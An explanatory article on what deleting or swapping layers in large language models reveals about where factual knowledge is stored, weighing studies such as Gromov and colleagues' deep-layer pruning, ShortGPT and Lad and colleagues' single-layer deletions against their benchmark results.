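# What deleting layers from language models shows about where facts are stored

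## The inference from deleting a layer to locating knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When someone asks it for the capital of France without supplying a document, the model can draw only on its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, so the weights must encode the fact somehow. They are arranged in a stack of similarly built layers, 32 to 80 in the models most relevant here. Researchers have long asked whether facts are stored at a particular depth in the stack.

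Researchers can investigate where a model stores facts by deleting layers and testing what it can still do. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) could remove up to roughly half the layers of Llama-2-70B, a Meta model with public weights, before its scores on common question-answering tests collapsed. They concluded that the shallow layers, the ones nearest the input, likely play a critical role in storing knowledge. Inferring this from the test scores requires several assumptions, which are easier to judge with an understanding of how the model works.

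### What a layer does, and what deleting it does

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer has an attention part followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP acts on each position separately. In "The capital of France is", only attention can carry information from the position of "France" to that of "is", where the answer has to appear. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

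Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the name for this running vector is the residual stream. Gromov and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, $\theta^{(\ell)}$ stands for that layer's weights, and $f$ is everything that its attention and MLP parts add. The equation hides some detail inside $f$, notably layer normalization, a rescaling of the vector before each part reads it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls its own version of the formula schematic for that reason. But the additive form is real, and applying it over all $L$ layers gives

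$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

The final vector is the token's original embedding plus what each layer added. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. So in principle, something layer 10 adds can reach the output matrix without further processing by layers 11 to 79.

Layer deletion means skipping a layer, so that its input passes unchanged to the next one. Another name for it is zero ablation, since it amounts to setting that layer's $f$ to zero. Suppose we delete layer $k$ and write $\tilde{x}$ for the residual stream in the cut model. Subtracting one sum from the other gives the change at the output:

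$$x^{(L)} - \tilde{x}^{(L)} = f(x^{(k)}, \theta^{(k)}) + \sum_{\ell=k+1}^{L-1} \left[ f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)}) - f(\tilde{x}^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)}) \right]$$

The term before the sum is the deleted layer's own contribution. The sum is the change in what the later layers add, since each now receives an input that it never received in training. Gromov and colleagues expect deletion to do little harm where $f$ is small compared with the stream, because the layer's input and output are then nearly the same vector and removing the layer barely affects the layers above.

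In an 80-layer model, the knock-on sum has 78 terms if we delete the second layer but only one if we delete the second-to-last. Gromov and colleagues therefore predict, before running any experiment, that deleting a shallow layer should hurt the model much more than deleting a deep one. This prediction doesn't depend on what the layers store, so a model with its facts spread evenly over all its layers would probably show the same pattern of damage.

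### Which knowledge is in question

"Knowledge" here means facts that one can recover from a model's weights alone. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained versions of the T5 model to answer quiz questions with no supporting text, a task they named closed-book question answering. The version with 11 billion parameters answered about half the questions on one trivia test correctly.

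Finding an answer in a passage in the prompt is a different ability from recalling it from training. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared the two in nanochat, a family of small models. Accuracy rose sharply in every model when the prompt included relevant passages from its training data. Although the models had been trained on those passages, they could not reliably produce the answers without them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tested models trained on anonymized text. On LAMA, a set of factual fill-in-the-blank statements, one model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7% after ordinary training and 3.9% after training on anonymized text. But on questions that came with a text, the models trained on anonymized text had confidence estimates that tracked their correctness more closely than those of the ordinarily trained models.

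Reasoning is also distinct from storing knowledge, because a model can encode a rule in its weights and still fail to apply it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, which correctly expanded the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

Recalling even a simple fact depends on both storage (the weights that encode the fact) and read-out (the later computation that turns it into an output token). If a model answers wrongly after losing a layer, the deletion may have damaged either one.

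### The tests and their answer formats

Eight benchmarks recur in the deletion studies.

- MMLU, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has exam questions in 57 subjects with four options each, so guessing scores 25%.
- BoolQ, which Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced in *BoolQ*, has yes/no questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer.
- TriviaQA has some 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts ("What is solid CO2 commonly called?"); Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, supplied evidence documents, which closed-book tests leave out.
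- Natural Questions has real Google queries, for which Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, had annotators mark answers on Wikipedia pages.
- HellaSwag gives the start of a scene (a man on a water ski, in the sample that *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) prints) and asks which of four endings comes next.
- ARC has 7,787 grade-school science questions; Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, put those that defeated two simple algorithms into a separate Challenge set.
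- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, chosen so that people can guess it from the whole passage but not from the last sentence.
- GSM8K has grade-school mathematics word problems, and the model usually writes out its working before the final number.

A test's result depends on how the answer is collected as well as on what is asked. In multiple-choice scoring, the model doesn't write an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues end each prompt with "Answer:", compare the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D, and count the most probable one as its choice. Some evaluations compare the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters, but the right answer is still one of the candidates provided.

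In open generation, the model writes its answer without seeing any options, and a program compares it with a reference. Guessing scores close to zero, but the program can mark acceptable answers wrong. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers to Natural Questions that their program had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were real errors. The rest were correct answers in different words, correct answers missing from the reference list, or responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing when they were asked.

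The two formats can give different results for the same fact. A weak trace of the fact may be enough for a model to pick Canberra from a list of four cities, but not to produce the name. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the same MMLU questions both ways and got quite different results for which layers matter.

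### The argument, premise by premise

Gromov and colleagues' principle is that if removing a layer does not affect performance on common question-answering benchmarks, then that layer's weights are not necessary for storing the knowledge needed to answer those questions. People tend to take away a stronger form of the argument, which in full is:

1. The benchmark measures stored facts.
2. Removing the layers leaves the score nearly unchanged.
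3. Had those layers held the facts, and no other layers held them, the score would have fallen.
4. Fine-tuning after the removal did not put the facts back.

Therefore the facts are not in those layers.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Because premise 3 includes the words "and no other layers held them", the premises show only that the removed layers were not the only place where the facts could be found. If two layers each encoded the same fact, the model could still recall it after either one was deleted, so this test can't show that a layer did not encode the fact. Striking those words from premise 3 would make the argument valid, but the premise would then require proof that nothing else in the network can supply what the removed layers held. Gromov and colleagues word their claim more carefully, as "not necessary for storing", and they leave open a second explanation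 of their results, that current training methods fail to make proper use of the deeper layers.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks because the benchmarks don't test knowledge alone. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MMLU tests both world knowledge and problem solving. BoolQ is even less suited to testing stored knowledge because it gives the model the relevant passage. Clark, Lee and colleagues found that models given only the question did very poorly, and that just 8.5% of the questions in their sample needed outside knowledge to connect the passage to the question. Gromov and colleagues describe BoolQ as reading comprehension, yet *GPTailor* (2025), a later work on layer removal, lists it under "Knowledge" in its results. HellaSwag's category also varies between papers, with Gromov and colleagues using it to test reasoning and Song and colleagues using it to test knowledge. If a model's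 BoolQ score stays flat after layers are removed, that is good evidence that those layers were not needed for reading a paragraph, but very little evidence about where facts such as a country's capital are stored.

Premise 2 depends on what "nearly" means. In a crude model of a four-option test, the network either knows the fact or guesses. Llama-2-70B scores about 69% on MMLU, which would mean that it knows the facts for about 59% of the questions and guesses on the rest. If a deletion destroyed one in ten of those facts, the network would still guess some of the answers correctly, so its score would drop by only 4.4 points. Real networks can also have partial knowledge, which would make the drop smaller still. A drop of a point or two is therefore compatible with the loss of several per cent of the facts.

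Premise 4 concerns healing, a short fine-tuning run that repairs the mismatch between the newly joined layers. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Although that text contains facts, they argue that healing only repairs the mismatch and teaches nothing new. As evidence, they compare two ways of choosing which layers to cut, one careful and one crude. The crude cut left Llama-2-70B near chance without healing, but after healing it did about as well as the careful cut. For MMLU, a simpler reason to grant the premise is that scores held up fairly well after the careful cut, even before healing.

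### The converse inference

Researchers also make the reverse argument, that if deleting a layer damages factual answers, the facts must have been in it. *PruneCD* (2025) relies on this argument to find the layers most responsible for encoding factual knowledge. It deletes one layer at a time and selects those whose loss most lowers a multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. The reason the score falls matters a great deal for locating facts, but it hardly matters for *PruneCD*'s purpose, which is to build a deliberately worse copy of the model and contrast it with the full one.

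A deleted layer may have stored the fact, retrieved it, or only put the residual stream into a form that every later layer depends on. Song and colleagues found that removing layers near the input cut accuracy by up to 0.3 on HellaSwag and by up to 0.8 on a key–value lookup task. They conclude from such results that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers. But deleting an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and these effects add up, so it should cause heavy damage on almost any task. To tie the damage to facts in particular, one would want to see that the model can still do a task that needs no stored facts, such as copying a word from the prompt, after the same deletion.

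This inference is also in tension with premise 4, that healing adds no facts. The crude cut took Llama-2-70B close to chance on MMLU, and a little fine-tuning brought the score back up. If premise 4 is true, the facts were still in the remaining layers while the model was scoring near chance, so a score can collapse while storage stays intact. The collapse could show a loss of facts only if healing put them back, which would make premise 4 false.

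### Three pictures of where facts sit

Gromov and colleagues favour the view, which Song and colleagues restate, that shallow layers store facts and deep layers handle more complicated computation such as mathematical reasoning. If so, deleting deep layers should not impair factual recall in either answer format, as long as the remaining layers can still pass the answer on.

A rival view is that the middle layers store facts and later layers read them out. Gromov and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, trace this view to Meng and colleagues (2022), who located factual associations in the middle layers. It also fits the account of Geva and colleagues (2023), in which MLPs enrich the representation of the subject and attention heads then extract the requested attribute. If this view is right, deleting later layers could ruin an answer without removing the stored fact, and open generation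 should suffer sooner than multiple choice. But this view overlaps with the view that facts are stored in shallow layers. Deleting the upper half of an 80-layer model leaves about 40 layers, so a fact stored at layer 35 is near the middle of the original model and still in the half that remains.

Facts may instead be spread over most of the model's layers. Hase and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view after trying to edit facts in place, and Gromov and colleagues list it among their open questions. Two versions of this view predict different results. If each layer holds a fragment of every fact, the score should fall a little with each deletion. If many layers each hold enough to answer alone, the score should stay flat until few of them are left. The view that facts are stored in the shallow layers also predicts a flat score at first, when deletion starts from the deep end.

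## Removing blocks of deep layers

Gromov and colleagues cut a block of consecutive layers out of each of seven models with public weights, briefly fine-tuned what remained, and tested it on question answering. They repeated this with larger blocks until the scores collapsed. Each run fit on a single graphics card.

### How the method chooses a block

For a given number $n$ of layers to remove, the method has five steps.

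1. Run a sample of texts through the intact model and record the residual stream at the last token of each text, on its way into every layer.
2. For each possible starting layer $\ell$, measure the angle between the stream entering layer $\ell$ and the stream entering layer $\ell+n$, and average over the texts.
3. Pick the starting layer $\ell^*$ with the smallest average.
4. Delete layers $\ell^*$ to $\ell^*+n-1$, so that the stream that used to enter layer $\ell^*$ goes straight into layer $\ell^*+n$.
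5. Optionally, heal the model.

The last token is the one to measure because attention in these models only reaches backwards, so no other position can depend on the whole text. The measure itself is the angular distance

$$d(x^{(\ell)}, x^{(\ell+n)}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\| \, \|x^{(\ell+n)}\|}\right)$$

The fraction in brackets is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the arccosine turns it into an angle, and dividing by $\pi$ puts the angle on a scale from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.95, for example, corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees and a distance of about 0.10.

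If the distance is small, the block should be safe to remove because, as with a single layer, the first layer after the cut still receives almost the input it had in training. The distance doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, but this matters little because each layer rescales the stream before processing it.

Still, two vectors that point "nearly the same way" can differ substantially. Turning a vector by 18 degrees requires adding a perpendicular component about a third as long as the vector, which is easily large enough to encode a fact. Later layers can also amplify a small difference into a large one. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that one can build a transformer that has perfect accuracy on a dataset but drops to zero when the layer that changes its input least is deleted,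 even if that change is arbitrarily small.

Their proof concerns a purpose-built network, but they found milder cases in real ones. In OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, layer 16 barely changes the direction of the residual stream, yet deleting it cut accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. Across the middle layers of three models, the correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy had a magnitude of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. The distance can therefore identify candidates for removal with little computation, but the model has to be tested without those layers to find out whether it still works.

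### Why deep layers look alike

Gromov and colleagues averaged the distances over 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of filtered web text. In most models, deep layers resembled their neighbours much more than shallow layers did theirs, but blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest distances. The method therefore usually picks a block of deep layers that ends before the last one.

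Some of this follows from the architecture, which weakens it as evidence that deep layers do little. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ShortGPT* that each layer takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input, so its output has about the same length however long the stream has grown. The stream gets longer with depth, and in an untrained network its length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers passed.

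A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, so that the stream entering layer $\ell$ has length $\sqrt{\ell}$. The cosine between that layer's input and output is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\ell+1}}$$

which is 0.89 at layer 4 and 0.99 at layer 64. The angular distances are 0.15 and 0.04. A network with random weights, which stores no facts at any depth, would already look as though its deep layers barely mattered.

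The proof by Men and colleagues covers only untrained networks, though they observe the same pattern in trained ones. Training could add other reasons for the similarity. But because the pattern appears even in networks that contain no knowledge, it can't count as evidence about where knowledge is stored, so the argument depends entirely on the test scores.

### Sudden collapse on MMLU, slow rise in loss

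The seven models were three sizes of Llama-2, two of Qwen (from Alibaba), Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To heal them, Gromov and colleagues used QLoRA, a technique that compresses the model's weights, freezes them and trains only small added matrices called adapters. They trained the models with up to 7 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of C4 and the larger ones on 328 million. Llama-2's original training used more than 2 trillion tokens, so healing added less than 0.02% to that total.

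As the removed blocks grew, accuracy on MMLU stayed roughly flat and then fell sharply to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Healing modestly improved accuracy before the drop and slightly delayed the drop. The block size at which accuracy fell differed greatly between model families.

| Model | Layers | Share removed at collapse | Layers removed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 45–55% | 14–18 |
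| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 45–55% | 18–22 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 45–55% | 36–44 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | about 35% | 11 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | about 25% | 8 |
| Qwen-7B | 32 | about 20% | 6 |
| Qwen-14B | 40 | about 20% | 8 |

The curves for BoolQ had the same shape, though the models needed healing more on that benchmark. Changing the number or order of worked examples in the MMLU prompt, or the random seed for fine-tuning, made little difference to Llama-2-13B's results.

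Gromov and colleagues interpret the flat stretch as showing that the essential knowledge survives the cut, and the fall as the point where it is lost. If so, the table suggests that facts are stored in roughly the first half of Llama-2's layers but extend four-fifths of the way up Qwen's. That is possible, but Qwen also has odd patches of high similarity among its shallow layers, which Gromov and colleagues think probably explain why it tolerates so little pruning. A model's collapse point may depend as much on where the method cuts as on where facts are stored.

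They also measured how well the pruned models predicted held-out C4 text, using cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that comes next. Before healing, the loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same pruning fraction at which the question-answering scores collapsed. After healing, it rose slowly and continuously up to a pruning fraction of at least 80%.

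After healing, a Llama-2-70B with 60% of its layers removed predicts web text nearly as well as the intact model but scores at chance on MMLU. Part of the contrast may come from the two measures, since accuracy changes only when the top-ranked option changes. But the healed model still processes language quite well, so a general failure to process language can't explain the collapse on MMLU. The model has lost either the facts or some step needed to turn them into the right answer letter, and the MMLU score alone doesn't show which.

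### The same result from ShortGPT

Men and colleagues arrived at a similar method independently and at almost the same time. They score layers one by one instead of in blocks, and call the score Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_t \, \cos\left(x_t^{(\ell)}, x_t^{(\ell+1)}\right)$$

Here $x_t^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and cos is cosine similarity. The average runs over all tokens of the sample texts, whereas Gromov and colleagues used only the last token of each text. A layer with an average cosine of 0.95 gets a score of 0.05. This method removes the layers with the lowest scores, wherever they are in the model, and doesn't heal the model afterwards.

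The chosen layers turned out to be adjacent, although nothing required them to be. The conference version of *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists layers 21 to 29 for Llama-2-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, and layers 26 to 35 for Llama-2-13B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 39. The lists were the same whether the sample texts were books or MMLU questions.

Llama-2-7B scored 45.39 on MMLU before the cut and 43.96 after it. Llama-2-13B fell from 55.00 to 54.69 in the main results, although the pruned model's score is listed as 52.2 in the introduction. Two models from the Chinese company Baichuan lost more. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.87 to 45.77, and the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 59.50 to 52.11. None of these models was fine-tuned after the cut, so they could not have learned their answers from new text.

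Two other results in the same tables make the MMLU figures harder to interpret. Removing nine layers from a compressed copy of Llama-2-7B left MMLU almost unchanged (43.17 before, 43.35 after) but raised perplexity on books from 8 to 41. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. So a model can become far worse at predicting text while its MMLU score holds steady. On BoolQ, which supplies a passage containing the answer, pruning lowered Llama-2-13B's score by 20 points (82.39 to 62.48) but raised the smaller model's by 3. Even if a flat MMLU score shows that the deleted layers held no facts, the fall on BoolQ shows that they did something else that question answering sometimes needs.

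### Could healing have put the facts back?

Gromov and colleagues' main evidence for premise 4, that healing adds no facts, is the comparison with a cruder cut. This cut keeps the last layer and deletes the ones just below it. To remove 20 of 80 layers, for example, it deletes the 60th to the 79th. Choosing layers this way requires no measurements and no running of the full model.

Without healing, Llama-2-70B's accuracy falls quickly towards chance as the removed block grows, and its loss rises steeply after even small cuts. With healing, accuracy before the collapse is only slightly lower than with the similarity-based method, the collapse perhaps comes slightly later, and the two methods' loss curves almost coincide.

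The comparison is weaker evidence for the premise than it may seem, because both pruned models were trained on the same C4 text. Both would have been exposed to any fact in that text, so they would have performed equally well whether or not the premise is true. Other results in the paper support the premise better.

Models cut past the point of collapse received the same healing on the same tokens, but their MMLU scores stayed at chance. If a few hundred million tokens of web text could teach a model the answers to exam questions in 57 subjects, those scores should have recovered too. A sceptic could reply that a model cut so deeply may be unable to use what it learns, in which case the failure would be weak evidence about milder cuts.

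The size of the adapters supports the same conclusion. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions fine-tuning can change in each weight matrix. Gromov and colleagues began with a rank of 64 and found that smaller ranks generally gave better MMLU scores, ending with 8 for Llama-2-70B, 4 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Llama-2-7B. At rank 2, the adapters of an uncut Llama-2-7B would have about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with nearly 7 billion frozen ones. In Mistral-7B, smaller ranks also made the loss on C4 worse. So the more a model learned from C4, the worse it did on MMLU, the opposite of what one would expect if C4 were supplying the answers. Gromov and colleagues suspect that the larger adapters overfit to C4, which is probably poorer text than the models' original training data. However, they chose the ranks by MMLU score, which slightly inflates the healed models'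 results on that test.

One of the rules that Men and colleagues compared deletes layers from the end of the model, including the last. Without healing, it did well on MMLU and rather badly on perplexity. If the same is true of Llama-2-70B, the crude cut fails without healing because it keeps the last layer, which then receives a vector unlike those it received in training. The answer would already be in the stream at the point of the cut, and healing would only have to get it through the last layer. The last layer does seem unusual. Deleting it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, and nearly all of that increase came from removing its MLP, which Men and colleagues regard as effectively part of the output classifier.

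Premise 4 is therefore fairly safe for the healing that Gromov and colleagues used, but less safe for some later methods. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pruned models on answers that the unpruned model had written. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter of its layers removed recovered 91.4% of its original performance on classification benchmarks, 25.9 points more than it did after training on the answers that came with the dataset. The gain may come from the familiar style of the model-written answers. But those answers also contain whatever facts the full model used in writing them, so this training could copy knowledge into the pruned model.

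*Ghosted Layers* (2026) uses no training. It inserts a single linear map at the cut, calculated to reduce the difference between the vector the next layer received before the deletion and the one it receives now. This is almost purely a repair of the interface between the layers on either side of the cut, though a map fitted to imitate the deleted block could also restore a little of what the block contributed.

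Heavy healing creates a different problem for the argument. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a random quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers and fine-tuned the model. On average over five random draws, it did about as well as models from which they had removed carefully chosen layers. If being removable showed that a layer isn't needed for storing knowledge, results like these would soon imply that no layer in the model is needed for it. The choice of layers did matter when they removed more of them. With half the layers gone, their own method scored 42.2% on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 20.5% for random removal.

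They fine-tuned for up to ten passes over the data and reported the pass that scored best on the test set, so the fine-tuning may well have taught the models the tasks. Gromov and colleagues used lighter healing on C4 and found that Llama-2-7B did clearly worse on MMLU when they removed random or shallow layers than when they removed the similar ones. This comparison matters for their conclusion because it shows that the deep block is easier to spare than other layers. It doesn't show why, and damage that accumulates through the later layers would produce the same ranking.

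### Which abilities fail first

The healed models got steadily worse at predicting text while their MMLU scores stayed flat, so some ability must have been declining. Gromov and colleagues considered two hypotheses. Deep layers might be unnecessary for storing knowledge but useful for more complicated computation, such as reasoning, or they might be necessary whenever the model has to generate many tokens before its answer.

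Gromov and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, where the model writes out its working, on HellaSwag, where it picks one of four endings, and on a version of MMLU in which it writes a chain of thought before answering. Scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag declined as soon as any layers were removed. Scores on chain-of-thought MMLU stayed flat for a stretch, much as they did on ordinary MMLU. They see this as initial evidence for the reasoning hypothesis, since chain-of-thought MMLU withstood some layer removal despite its long outputs, while HellaSwag declined immediately without them.

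The chain-of-thought result is weaker than it looks on the graph. The unpruned model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, against about 69% when it answered directly. The written reasoning can't have been helping much, so a pruned model could write worse reasoning without scoring lower. The chain-of-thought score also had only 18 points to fall before reaching chance, compared with 44 for the direct score.

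The immediate decline on HellaSwag is also doubtful evidence that reasoning needs all the layers, because it depended partly on which layers were removed. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B and saw much the same pattern when they removed layers by cosine similarity. When they instead removed whichever layer reduced accuracy least on the task's training questions, HellaSwag accuracy started at about 79% and was still above 75% with 22% of the layers gone. GSM8K accuracy fell little after the first two removals.

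Mathematics scores collapse more consistently. In the 2025 results of Men and colleagues, GSM8K fell from 15.69 to 1.60 in Llama-2-7B and from 28.89 to 2.35 in Llama-2-13B, after cuts that barely affected MMLU. Their results for XSum, a summarization test, are less stable across versions of the paper. Llama-2-7B dropped from 19.40 to 0.67 in the 2024 version but from 18.54 to 11.13 in the later one. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four recent models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Every model kept at most 7% of its original score on mathematics and on function calling, in which the model writes a structured request to another program.

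Healing recovers only part of a pruned model's mathematical ability. Shrestha and colleagues fully fine-tuned pruned models on solutions that the unpruned models had written for GSM8K's training problems. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Mistral-7B reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

Men and colleagues attribute the failures to errors that accumulate during generation. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) gives a similar explanation: multiple-choice tasks need only the first decoding step, whereas in longer outputs each deviation feeds into the next step. This is close to Gromov and colleagues' second hypothesis, which they thought less likely.

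To get round the problem, Men and colleagues devised ShortGPT-gen, a variant in which prompt tokens skip the redundant layers but every generated token passes through all of them. Scores on GSM8K then recovered almost entirely, to 14.71 and 26.91. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, Llama-2-13B scored 63.58 when intact, 46.00 when all tokens skipped the layers and 62.70 when only the prompt tokens did.

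This result is among the more informative about where facts are stored, although Men and colleagues were trying to save computation. The model could evidently process a question about Aristotle without its deep layers and still answer about as well as before. It needed those layers while generating the answer, which fits better with them reading out facts than storing them. But the generated text can mention Aristotle again, so the deep layers could still be contributing facts at that stage.

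Accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation either. Shrestha and colleagues gave models sums like "(7 + 5) - 6" and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors could not build up over a long output. Deleting single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still caused large drops in accuracy, which means the arithmetic itself had suffered. This supports the idea that some layers matter more for computation than for knowledge, but the drops came from deleting middle layers, not the deepest ones.

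### Wasted depth or shallow storage

Gromov and colleagues leave open two explanations, that training wastes the deep layers and that the shallow layers store the knowledge. Both could be true, but they lead to different predictions about other models. If the deep layers are idle because training wastes them, more thoroughly trained models should be harder to prune.

There are signs of this. Removing 27% of Llama-2-7B's layers lowered its margin over guessing on MMLU by 7%. Meta trained its successor, Llama-3-8B, on several times as much text. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25% of that model's layers, chosen by cosine similarity, without healing, its score dropped from 65.1 to 44.1, a loss of more than half its margin. That left it about level with the pruned Llama-2-7B, which scored 44.0. The small models that Dhoka and colleagues tested were also fragile. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about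 three-quarters of its margin when they removed seven of its 28 layers. Llama-3.2-1B fell to chance when they removed two of its 16, though it had started only 7 points above chance.

These comparisons change the model's size, design and training data at once, so they don't isolate the effect of more training. Some of the loss in Llama-3-8B was also avoidable. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers by their effect on MMLU training questions, they removed the same share and kept a score of 63.0. The newer model still had layers it could do without, but the similarity measure was no longer a good way to find them.

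In a 2024 workshop abstract, Gromov and colleagues concluded that removable parameters are "likely not useful for storing knowledge". Their conference paper had called them only "not necessary". The experiments support only this weaker claim, because the removed layers could hold second copies of facts, which would be useful but not necessary.

Gromov and colleagues leave open whether knowledge is generally stored in shallow layers, in middle layers or in no particular place. They suggest checking whether different kinds of question fail at different depths, which might indicate that the knowledge behind them is in different layers. But the same pattern would appear if all the facts were in the same layers and some questions took more steps to answer.

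## Deleting and swapping single layers, and the proposed stages of inference

Removing a large block of layers shows how much of a model one can do without, while deleting one layer at a time measures the damage at each depth separately. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, and also swapped pairs of neighbouring layers. Neither change did much harm in the middle of the network. From these results and several other measurements, they proposed that language models process their input in four stages, and they associated factual knowledge with the second.

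The first version of *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* called the stages universal on the basis of eight models, and said that models with more layers were more robust. The June 2025 revision covers 16 models from five families, with 12 to 48 layers and 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It adds the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, maps of the similarity between layers, and results on HellaSwag, LAMBADA and ARC-Easy (the ARC questions outside the Challenge set). The abstract of the published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), presents the stages as a hypothesis instead of the June revision's framework, and renames the last stage. The main deletion and swapping results still come from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which are small by current standards.

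### What the two interventions change

Write $f_\ell(x)$ for what layer $\ell$ adds when the residual stream $x$ enters it. The stream that leaves a pair of neighbouring layers is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intact:} \quad & x + f_\ell(x) + f_{\ell+1}\big(x + f_\ell(x)\big) \\
\text{layer } \ell \text{ deleted:} \quad & x + f_{\ell+1}(x) \\
\text{swapped:} \quad & x + f_{\ell+1}(x) + f_\ell\big(x + f_{\ell+1}(x)\big)
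\end{aligned}$$

Swapping two layers keeps all the weights but gives each of the two a somewhat different input from the one it had in training. Lad and colleagues matched each swap with the deletion of the layer that the swap delays. For example, the swapped order 1-2-4-3-5 is matched with 1-2-4-5, which leaves out layer 3. The formulas show that the swapped model is the deleted model plus the missing layer's contribution, added one step late.

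They ran each altered model on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of mixed text, and compared its predictions with the intact model's. One measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $P(v)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $v$ and $Q(v)$ is the altered model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The other measure was the share of positions at which both models ranked the same token first.

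The two measures can disagree. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.23, but the top token hasn't changed, so the second measure shows no damage. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny disturbance can change which one comes first. Neither measure takes the right answer into account, so if the intact model is wrong and the altered one makes the same mistake, the prediction still counts as kept.

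### Damage at each depth

Without fine-tuning, the altered models kept 72–95% of the intact models' top predictions. That range almost certainly excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The models were also sensitive to changes in the last few layers, but deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage. Scores on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA followed a similar pattern.

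After losing its first layer, a model spread its probability thinly over many tokens rather than getting stuck repeating one. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. It converts each token's vector into the form that all later layers read, so without it they receive input unlike anything they received in training. The deletion ruined predictions of ordinary text in general, including grammar, so the loss of a shared input format explains the damage much better than the loss of stored facts does. Treating the damage as a measure of where facts are stored would imply that the first layer contains nearly all of them.

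The effect of swapping the last two layers varied by model family. In some models, it did about as much harm as disturbing the first layer, while the GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions.

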